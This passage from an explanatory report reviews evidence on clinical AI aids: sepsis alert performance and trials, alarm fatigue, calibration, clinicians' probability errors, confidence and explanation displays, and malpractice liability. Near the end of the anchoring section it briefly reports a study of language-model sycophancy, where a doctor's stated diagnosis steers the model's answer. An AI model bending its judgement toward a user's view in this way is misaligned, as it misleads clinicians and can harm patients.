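Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute after each alert, the AUC fell to 0.53. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early false alarm, and the mute that follows silences the alerts that would have come at the right time.

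Showing clinicians the score would still not tell them the probability of sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the new version of the model silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals. A score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Even at cutoffs so high that few patients reached them, fewer than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

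### Asking clinicians to confirm or dismiss

Johns Hopkins University developed a rival system, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS), and introduced it at five hospitals from 2018. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at one of these hospitals, reports that the hospital had previously used a pop-up alert based on simple rules. TREWS instead puts an icon in the clinician's patient list, without interrupting them. Clicking the icon opens a page with the reasons for the alert and the estimated probability of severe sepsis. The clinician then records whether they think the patient has sepsis.

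Over two years, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases. The table compares these results with those from tests of Epic's model. The hospitals used different definitions of sepsis and different cutoffs, so small differences between the results mean little.

| System and place | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were true | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|
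| Epic version 1, Michigan | 33% | 12% | 7 |
| Epic version 1, two county emergency departments | 15% | 8% | 12 |
| Epic version 2, four health systems | 60% | 13–26% | 3–7 |
| Epic version 2, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 11% | 8 |
| Epic version 2, near Boston, by patient | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Epic version 2, near Boston, by prediction | – | 4% | 24 |
| TREWS, Johns Hopkins | 82% | 25% | 3 |

The second row comes from *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which counted an alarm as true only if sepsis followed within six hours.

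Clinicians recorded a judgement on 28,243 of the TREWS alerts, or 89%, and did so within three hours for 73%. They confirmed 38% of the alerts they judged. The published percentages allow a rough reconstruction of how good those judgements were:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
| Dismissed | about 2,200 | about 15,400 | 17,599 |
| Total | about 7,600 | about 20,600 | 28,243 |

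The clinicians' judgments added information. About 27% of the patients in the table had sepsis, compared with 51% of those whose alerts clinicians confirmed and 12 or 13% of those whose alerts they dismissed. But clinicians also dismissed the alerts of about 2,200 patients who had sepsis or later developed it. They were more likely to do so when the patient lacked the typical symptoms. Some of those dismissals may have been correct at the time, since clinicians were judging whether the patient already had sepsis. The scoring also makes clinicians look slightly more accurate than they were, because whether a patient counted as having sepsis depended partly on what clinicians ordered.

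### Did the TREWS alerts save lives?

Roy Adams and colleagues at Johns Hopkins studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjusting for how the patients presented and how ill they were. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* gives the relative reduction as 18.7%. Together, these figures imply adjusted death rates of roughly 14% with confirmation within three hours and 18% without it.

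The researchers call this an association, because patients whose alerts waited may have had an overstretched team. An invented example shows how large that effect could be. Suppose the alerts have no effect on deaths. A calm ward and an overstretched ward each have 100 patients with sepsis, and 10% die on the calm ward and 20% on the overstretched one. Clinicians promptly confirm 80 alerts on the calm ward and 40 on the overstretched one.

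| | Prompt | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Calm ward | 8 deaths among 80 | 2 deaths among 20 |
| Overstretched ward | 8 deaths among 40 | 12 deaths among 60 |
| Both | 16 among 120 (13.3%) | 14 among 80 (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation seems to reduce mortality by 4 points when the two wards are combined, although it makes no difference on either ward. Adjusting for how ill the patients were wouldn't correct this if they were equally ill on both wards.

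Doctors can confirm an alert faster when a patient's sepsis is obvious, and they would probably have treated that patient quickly without the alert. Every patient in the comparison triggered an alert, so even a perfect adjustment would show the benefit of responding promptly, not of having TREWS. The Johns Hopkins team also found that patients got antibiotics about 1.9 hours sooner when clinicians promptly confirmed the alert, but that comparison has the same weaknesses. The university and two of the researchers are entitled to income from the company that licenses TREWS.

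### Trials that switched alerts on at random

The SCREEN trial had the control group that the TREWS study lacked. It included about 60,000 adults on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, the software calculated the alert on every ward from the start but kept it hidden. Every two months, the researchers revealed it on five more wards, in random order. The score used only fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state, and any two of these triggered an alert to the nurse and the physician. NEJM Journal Watch adds that the hospitals trained their staff and expected them to acknowledge each alert.

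Patient Safety Learning's *Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (2024) reports that deaths in hospital within 90 days were significantly lower with the alert. This is much better evidence than the TREWS comparison, although some wards switched to COVID-19 patients during the trial. It also suggests that an alert can help without a sophisticated model if staff know what to do when it arrives.

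In smaller randomised trials, alerts have mostly sped up treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis in which a flag in the record and a message to the pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a Thai hospital, which had less to gain because it already treated patients quickly, an alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68% but cut the median time by only four minutes.

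Not every trial has found a benefit. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, another 2026 review, lists a trial by Scott and colleagues in which sepsis outcomes did not materially change. It also describes an evaluation by Verma and colleagues that shows how simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. Mortality fell after the hospital introduced the tool, but when the researchers compared this fall with the change in a control group, the result was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

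Dutta and colleagues raise a different problem with a before-and-after study of Epic's model. The odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced the alert, but the study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alert led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate among recorded cases would fall even if treatment didn't improve.

Trials of electrocardiogram alerts have had equally mixed results. The largest, with 43,234 patients in Taiwan, tested an AI that looked for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. According to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, emergency patients with the alert waited a median of 82 minutes for doctors to reopen the artery, compared with 96 minutes without it. In another trial, with 15,965 patients, an AI alerted doctors to electrocardiograms that suggested a high risk of death.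 *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, and that the hazard of death among high-risk patients was 31% lower with the alert.

*Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, a 2025 trial in hospital inpatients, tested an AI that checks electrocardiograms for signs of a weakly pumping heart, which an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan of the heart) can confirm. The trial found no difference in two secondary outcomes: doctors ordered the scan for 17.1% of patients with the AI's report and 17.3% without it, and mortality was the same. Even for patients the AI rated as high-risk, doctors ordered no more scans with the report than without it.

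The difference may lie in what follows the alert. A suspected heart attack sets off an established emergency procedure, whereas a weak heart in a patient admitted for something else can seem less urgent. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises a study by Nahass and colleagues of an alert that automatically calls the hospital's emergency team when a patient's deterioration score is high. The team went out more often and fewer patients died, but this too was only an association.

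### When ignoring an alarm is right

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff who hear many false alarms to respond more slowly or not at all. The usual evidence for it is a high override rate. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023, and attributes this as much to alarm fatigue and workload as to the model.

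The override rate by itself can't show that anything is wrong. In the Michigan figures, 12% of alarms were true, so a doctor who examined every flagged patient and never made a mistake would dismiss 88% of the alarms. A doctor who dismissed 88% at random would have the same override rate but miss most of the 843 patients with sepsis. To distinguish the two, researchers have to check what happened to the patients whose alerts were dismissed, which is possible with the TREWS figures.

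Whether a 12% chance of sepsis justifies acting depends on the action. Under the threshold formula, giving antibiotics at 12% makes sense only if failing to treat sepsis is more than about seven times as bad as treating someone needlessly. At 4%, the share of alarms that were true in the Boston hospitals when counted by prediction, failing to treat would have to be more than 24 times as bad.

Going to see the patient does far less harm, so it has a much lower threshold, but it takes time. If each check took five minutes, clinicians in Michigan would have spent about 40 minutes for each sepsis patient they found, and more than three hours for each one who wasn't already getting prompt treatment. A nurse with other sick patients could reasonably decide that those hours would do more good if spent on them.

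Alarm fatigue can still do harm. A clinician who has learned that most alarms are false may stop looking for the features that distinguish the true ones. At Johns Hopkins, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if their unit had received many in the previous 24 hours, and in the evening and at night they were more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who had sepsis. The time of day and the number of other alerts are weak evidence of whether a particular patient has sepsis, so workload probably explains part of this behavior.

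### How a score loses its calibration

A cutoff that works when a hospital chooses it may not work a few years later. The Leeds program did worse when it moved to Scotland, but a score can also do worse in the same hospital if the patients change. According to Mayo Clinic Platform, a shift in patient characteristics during the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted an earlier sepsis algorithm.

Changes in definitions and coding can have the same effect. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions of sepsis to the same visits. They found sepsis in 2.9% of patients under the definition common in research, 2.0% under the one for public health surveillance, and 1.2% under the one used for American hospital quality reports. At a cutoff of 9, the model flagged about 42,000 visits, and 11% of those alarms were true under the research definition. Fewer than 6% could have been true under the quality-report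 definition, because only 2,366 visits met it. Switching from the research definition to the quality-report one could therefore make a hospital's alarms look about half as reliable, even if the software and patients stayed the same.

The hardest problem is that a successful alert can make an accurate score look wrong. Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a complication without extra treatment, so 300 of them would develop one. The hospital switches on the alert, and doctors treat these patients early, preventing half of the complications. Only 150 patients now have one, so the score appears to overstate the risk by a factor of two, although it was right about what would have happened without the alert.

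If the hospital then recalibrates the score to 15% and keeps its cutoff at 20%, these patients will no longer trigger the alert. Doctors will no longer give them early treatment, and the number of complications will return to 300.

A sepsis alert can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, and if the patient's organs are failing for some other reason, the patient will count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, and because it replaced an existing alert, clinicians' habits may not have changed much. But a stable rate is only partly reassuring,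 because newly labelled cases could offset prevented ones.

Running the model silently avoids both errors, since nobody can respond to a score they don't see. Dutta and colleagues did this and found no loss of discrimination over almost six months. That shows the patients and the hospitals' practices were fairly stable, but not what would happen once clinicians started responding to the alerts. To do this with a system already in use, a hospital would have to hide some alerts, ideally at random. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care.

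## How should a machine's probability be shown so that people use it well?

An alert leaves out most of the information in a risk score. Showing clinicians the probability itself would supply that information, but many clinicians handle probabilities badly, at least in written exercises.

In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked doctors about a disease that affects 1 in 1,000 people and a test for it with a false-positive rate of 5%. The doctors had to give the chance that a person with a positive result has the disease. If the test catches every case, then out of 1,000 people, the 1 with the disease tests positive, and so do about 50 healthy people. The chance is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%.

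Manrai and colleagues put the same question to 61 doctors and medical students at one hospital in 2014. Only 14 got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*, and attending physicians (6 of 25) did about as well as students (2 of 10). According to Don't Forget the Bubbles' *screening tests and statistics*, 44% of participants gave the most common answer, 95%. That figure is the share of healthy people the test correctly clears, and it is a poor guide to whether a person who tests positive has the disease.

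Doctors also struggle when the question describes a familiar kind of patient. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) surveyed 553 American primary care practitioners, most of them doctors, for *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*. Participants read four short cases and estimated the probability of disease before a test and after each possible result. The table compares their median estimates with the published evidence.

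| Disease | Estimate before the test | Evidence | Estimate after a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
| Cardiac ischaemia | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

Much of the error was in the practitioners' estimates before the test. A negative chest X-ray has a likelihood ratio of about 0.33, which should lower an 80% probability of pneumonia to 57%. The median answer was 50%, so the practitioners updated about correctly from an initial estimate that was far too high. They did worse with the exercise test for ischaemia, which they treated as roughly ten times as informative as it is. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* also found inflated initial estimates among 414 physicians in Istanbul. Their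 median estimate for breast cancer before any test was 10%, while the evidence suggested 0.2%.

It isn't clear how much harm this does. In Morgan's survey, 72.5% of practitioners would have given antibiotics even after a negative X-ray, when the true probability of pneumonia was 10 to 19%. Under the threshold formula, treating at that probability is reasonable if untreated pneumonia is at least four to nine times as bad as needless antibiotics. Morgan and colleagues suspect that practitioners often don't think in probabilities, so some may have decided to treat first and then written down a number to match.

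An aid that reports the probability of disease after the test does the arithmetic for the doctor and supplies the base rate, provided it uses the right one. If the aid only flags the patient, the doctor still has to work out how likely a patient with a positive result is to have the disease, as in Casscells's question.

### Percentages, counts and words

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage showed in 1995 that people reason better about what a test result means when they get natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as counts that preserve the base rate. If a doctor hears that, out of 1,000 women screened, 8 with breast cancer and 99 without it test positive, she only has to compare 8 with the 107 who test positive and doesn't need to multiply by the base rate.

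When probabilities are given as percentages, clinicians find the right answer in only about 10% of cases, according to *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the answers were wrong, depending on the problem, and on average confident errors outweighed confident correct answers. Specialists and senior physicians did better than residents, but physicians as a group did not do significantly better than students. Hefter and colleagues add that natural frequencies reduce the errors but don't eliminate them, and help some people more than others.

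A hospital could easily add a count to an alert. The first Epic sepsis alarm at Michigan might have read "12 of every 100 patients with this alert have sepsis", which would at least have corrected anyone who took it for a diagnosis. But the count describes the average flagged patient, so a doctor who already suspects sepsis can't learn from it how much the alert adds to that suspicion. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment saw an explicit probability for every X-ray and still counted the same evidence twice, so a better format probably wouldn't have prevented this error.

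Words are less informative than either kind of number, because doctors attach very different probabilities to a term such as "likely". If the threshold for treatment is 70% and a language model writes that a clot is likely, a doctor who takes this to mean 60% will wait, and one who takes it to mean 85% will treat. People also cannot check whether the model is well calibrated unless it gives a number.

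### Stating confidence, and staying silent

Many aids give a diagnosis with a confidence level, the machine's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. For a yes-or-no question, this is the probability in another form, since 90% confidence in "no pneumonia" is a 10% probability of pneumonia. Designers hope users will accept the diagnosis when confidence is high and check it more carefully when confidence is low.

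Clinicians respond in roughly this way. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, had 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians diagnose breast ultrasound images with an AI that was 81% accurate. When the AI's confidence was low, they trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer. When its confidence was high, they trusted it much more, but they relied on it too much and their accuracy fell. Everyone saw the versions of the display in the same order, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results.

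High confidence caused a similar problem in an experiment with electrocardiograms. Showing the machine's certainty improved diagnosis overall, but performance dropped when the machine was highly certain. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found only two studies of stated certainty, including this one, among 45 experiments with clinicians.

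We should expect doctors to follow some wrong advice even with a perfect display. If a machine is right in 95% of the cases where it states 95% confidence, a sensible doctor will usually follow it and will be wrong in most of the other 5%. The display does real damage if the machine is overconfident, or if doctors stop checking cases where they could have caught the error.

Showing low confidence doesn't reliably make people sceptical. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with a model that displayed an uncertainty score. They agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 responses where it was wrong. The study was tiny and had no comparison group, so it shows only that the scores weren't enough to prevent over-reliance. In *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, an experiment on workplace rather than medical decisions, people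 given wrong advice answered correctly 40% of the time when the AI's stated confidence was high and 45% when it was low, a difference that could be due to chance.

Language models can state their own confidence if asked. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) proposes showing clinicians only the answers where the model's confidence passes a cutoff, such as 6 on a scale of 1 to 10. Clinicians would then have fewer suggestions to check, and a larger share of them would be right. The paper makes a reasonable case for this but does not test it with clinicians.

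Agarwal's results also seem to favour withholding the AI's probability when it is in the middle of the scale, where the AI did harm. However, clinicians may interpret a missing prediction as reassurance. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding with written cases that each required several decisions. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either all of the AI's predictions or only those it did not withhold, and compared both with decisions made without AI. Withholding the potentially harmful predictions reduced the overall damage from wrong advice. But when clinicians were told that the AI had withheld a prediction, they missed more diagnoses and treatments than they did without AI, as *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) also points out.

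This resembles mammogram reading, where readers overlooked cancers that the software had not marked. When an AI abstains because it can't tell, the abstention is not evidence against the disease. A message saying so might help, but it is not known whether it would. For now, withholding uncertain predictions is probably a better choice where false alarms are the main danger than where missed cases are.

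A risk estimate can also affect what doctors do more than what they believe. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation, radiology residents scored breast images and recommended what to do next. When a language model's risk estimate was wrong, their scores stayed fairly accurate, but in 19.4% of the cases they scored correctly, they changed their recommendation to fit the estimate. Measuring only their diagnoses would have missed most of the harm.

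### Do explanations help doctors spot errors?

Regulators have called for AI models to come with explanations, on the theory that a doctor who can see the basis for a prediction will notice when it is bad. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this theory in the same experiment that showed that biased predictions made clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused each patient's respiratory failure.

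Participants were 73.0% accurate on two cases without AI. They then saw six cases with an AI model's predictions, and the model was systematically biased in three of them. A random half also saw image-based explanations, which highlight the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. The table shows the change from 73.0%, in percentage points.

| | Predictions only | Predictions with explanations |
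|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that gain could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the explanations might have helped somewhat, but they did not recover the full loss.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations openly pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Perhaps the participants didn't understand what the highlighting meant. A highlighted bone shows which part of the image affected the model's output, but the doctor still has to work out that the model was using old age as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

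Other experiments have had mixed results. Explanations improved performance in 5 of the 13 experiments in Jackson's review that measured it, made no difference in 6 and worsened it in 2. In three studies they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice. A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also had an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

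Some of the favourable results come from tests that could not have revealed harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI was right, so anything that made clinicians agree with it more often would have raised their scores. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) separately varied whether the advice and the explanation were correct. Explanations helped when both were right or both were wrong. When the advice was wrong but the explanation contained correct information, people were more likely to accept the wrong answer. This is a problem for language models, which can give accurate medical information alongside a mistaken diagnosis.

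Still, reasoning in prose may give a doctor more to check than a highlighted patch does. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4:

| Output | Model's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no help | Followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
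|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with reasons | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The step-by-step format looks much better than the other two, but the model was also more accurate when it used that format. The format still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model was right. The advantage was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three outputs were right or all three were wrong, although this excluded the cases where the format could have made the most difference. The figures in the last column are also unreliable, because the model made only 4 to 7 mistakes in each format and they were not all on the same cases. I think the result is a good reason to run a larger trial with the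 same diagnoses in every format.

Explanations fairly often make people feel more confident. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 kidney and obstetric clinicians became significantly more confident, but not significantly more accurate, when they used an AI that showed its reasoning.

### Before or after the doctor's own view?

Doctors think of a few possible diagnoses within seconds of meeting a patient, and those first ideas guide the questions they ask. Olga Kostopoulou's team therefore tested whether suggestions work better if doctors see them before they start to investigate. In *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs*, 297 English general practitioners (GPs) each diagnosed nine simulated patients online, requesting information as they went. One group had no help. A second saw a list of about 17 possible diagnoses,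 in random order and without probabilities, before asking anything. A third gave a diagnosis first and then saw the possible diagnoses that their questions had not yet ruled out.

| Group | Correct diagnoses | Odds ratio against no help |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 63% | – |
| Early list | 69% | 1.31 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.66) |
| Late list | 65% | 1.10 (0.88 to 1.37) |

Only the early list had a statistically significant effect, but the two intervals overlap heavily and the groups differed by only 4 points, so this doesn't establish that an early list is better than a late one. The cases also favoured the early list. The correct diagnosis was always on it, and in every case a more common disease could explain some of the symptoms. With patients who did have the common disease, a list of 17 alternatives would have helped less and might have misled some doctors.

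In *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system* (2017), Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues then built the early list into a working records system. This time the list put common diseases first, and its order changed as the GP recorded findings. Thirty-four GPs saw six actors playing patients without the tool and, on a later day, six more with it. Correct diagnoses rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, and the GPs did not order significantly more tests or take significantly longer.

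The GPs always used the tool in the second session, so practice could explain some of their improvement. The researchers dismissed this explanation because accuracy did not rise significantly within either session. But in the first session, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by an estimated 10% with each case. If that trend was real and carried over, six cases of practice would raise the odds by 77%, more than the 41% increase credited to the tool. The GPs also recorded about 12 symptoms and signs per patient with the tool, compared with fewer than 2 without it, so some of the benefit may have come from structured recording, as it did with the Leeds forms.

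The argument for having doctors make their own judgement before they see the machine's rests on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Do as AI say*, the paper on Gaube's experiment with chest X-rays, suggests that showing a diagnosis at the outset may lead physicians to look for features that fit it. A doctor who judges first can compare the two answers, but may also hold on to their own whether or not it is right. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting advice.

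Experiments have not shown that doctors are more accurate when they commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Committing first did not improve accuracy in Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, and the one study of order in Jackson's review found better performance when the AI's recommendation came first. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that radiology residents who read mammograms and then saw an AI's output changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. Most of the changes in confidence were increases, though a second look without AI might have had the same effect.

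Showing a list early helps a doctor who would never have thought of the right disease, while asking the doctor to commit first helps one who would otherwise have accepted a wrong answer. The list in Kostopoulou's first trial named many diseases in random order, which gives a doctor much less to anchor on than a single diagnosis with a probability of 85%. A system could therefore show an unranked list at the start, ask for the doctor's own estimate, and only then reveal its probability. With a language model, another reason to wait is that a doctor's stated diagnosis can steer the model's answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, a 2026 study, suggests recording the doctor's and the model's judgements before sharing either with the other, but describes this as an untested idea.

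### Feedback on past errors

To decide how much to trust a machine, a doctor needs to know how often each of them is right. But none of the 45 experiments in Jackson's review gave clinicians feedback on their performance with the AI, and only one followed how their use of it changed over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another 2026 review, lists feedback on the system's performance among the influences on appropriate trust, but that is weaker than evidence that such feedback corrects how much people rely on the system.

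Letting doctors see what happens to their patients may not be enough. The physicians in Vinas's experiments learned the outcome of each case immediately and still followed meaningless labels. A hospital's software could keep the tallies that doctors don't keep in their heads and show a doctor, for example, that the machine was right about 16 of the last 20 patients for whom the doctor overrode it.

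Feedback reports should show the doctor's errors beside the machine's, because people who see only an algorithm's mistakes have a good reason to stop using it. Even this might not work, since Dietvorst's participants often rejected the algorithm after seeing it outperform a human. In screening, doctors will also learn about false alarms from this feedback much faster than about missed cases, because missed cases are far rarer.

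### What researchers have tested on patients

Of the 45 studies in Jackson's review, 43 used surveys or simulations and only 2 took place in real clinical settings. The evidence for natural frequencies, confidence levels, explanations, and showing advice before or after the user's own judgment also comes from written problems, selected images and actors. These experiments can show that a display misleads people, as Jabbour's did, but an improvement of a few points on difficult cases may not carry over to a busy ward.

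Perforated appendices became rarer in the Leeds trials while surgeons were receiving feedback, which is some evidence that feedback helps patients. But the surgeons received it along with the forms and, in the later trial, the computer's output, so nobody knows how much the feedback contributed. The Saudi sepsis trial linked an alert to fewer deaths, but it compared the alert with no alert rather than with another way of presenting the same risk.

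The best evidence from real patients concerns where the probability appears. Unsupervised residents sent more patients home when the electrocardiograph printed the probability of ischaemia above the trace, but the trial in rural Colorado, where it was on a separate copy, found no significant change. Doctors can't use a probability on a page they don't read, but the Colorado hospitals also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't a clean test of placement.

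## Who is held responsible when clinician and machine disagree?

When a radiologist clears a scan that software has flagged, the hospital may keep a record of both answers. If the patient turns out to have had a bleed, a lawyer can show a jury that the machine was right. Few such cases reach a jury, but any doctor who uses these aids and expects to be punished for disagreeing with them has a reason to defer to them.

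A doctor can follow or override advice that is right or wrong, which gives four cases:

| | Doctor follows | Doctor overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | Patient gets the right care | Patient may come to harm, with the machine's correct answer on record |
| Advice wrong | Patient may come to harm from the machine's error | Patient gets the right care |

Malpractice law deals with the two cases in which the patient may come to harm, since an unharmed patient has nothing to sue for. Courts therefore see a very unrepresentative sample of overrides. Michigan's first sepsis alarm was wrong about seven times for every time it was right. A doctor who rightly dismissed seven alarms and wrongly dismissed the eighth could be sued only over the eighth.

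### What a reasonable doctor would do

To win a negligence claim, a patient must show that the doctor owed them a duty of care, that the doctor breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. Being wrong isn't a breach in itself. American courts have traditionally asked whether the doctor did what other doctors customarily do, and some now ask what a reasonable physician would have done.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out what this means for a doctor with an AI's treatment advice. The outcome depends on whether the AI recommends standard care, which is what competent doctors normally do in that situation. These are the four combinations in which the patient comes to harm:

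| AI recommends | The advice is | Doctor | Care the patient gets | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Right | Overrides | Nonstandard | Yes |
| Standard care | Wrong | Follows | Standard | No |
| Nonstandard care | Right | Overrides | Standard | No |
| Nonstandard care | Wrong | Follows | Nonstandard | Yes |

The last two columns match. On this analysis, doctors take a legal risk only when they depart from standard care, whatever the AI recommended. The safest way to use an AI is therefore as a "confirmatory tool", a phrase that AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes from the article. Price and colleagues saw this as a problem, because an AI that is better than doctors will sometimes recommend something that doctors don't usually do. If doctors ignore it then, patients lose most of the benefit.

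The scheme fits drug doses better than diagnoses. A radiologist who overlooks a bleed can't cite a standard answer for that scan. The two sides would argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed and how carefully one would have checked the AI's flag.

MedTech Dive reported that Price and colleagues expected the standard of care might eventually include using AI. David Simon, a law professor quoted by Medical Economics (2025), thinks this is very likely but will happen "gradually, in certain subspecialties, in fits and starts". Even then, a doctor wouldn't automatically be negligent for overriding an AI with a better average record. Negligence depends on what a person could reasonably have understood and done at the time, and a doctor may have good reason to think that a particular patient is an exception.

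Courts have had few chances to settle these questions, because most malpractice claims end in a private settlement and those that go to trial take years. Michelle Mello of Stanford and a co-author looked for guidance in more than 800 injury cases, including some that involved conventional software and some from outside healthcare, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*.

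Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, describes one of the few relevant rulings, in an Alabama wrongful death case over a tool that screened for heart abnormalities. The court did not hold the developer liable, because the developer's licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

### How jurors judge a doctor who rejects advice

Because there are so few verdicts to study, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested the four combinations in the table above. In March 2020, American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend a chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The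 patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion often decides the case, so the researchers also recruited doctors from four German university hospitals. The table groups both sets of results by the dose the patient received, and higher ratings are better for the doctor.

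| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,356 US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| 1,202 US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 1,358 German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| 248 German doctors, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Jurors seem to care about whether a doctor followed an AI's advice, not only about whether the care was standard. In a 2020 study, the advice affected participants' ratings of the doctor more than the dose did. Following the advice raised the rating by 1.22 points at either dose, while giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68. Participants thought it more reasonable to give five times the usual dose on an AI's advice than to give the usual dose against it.

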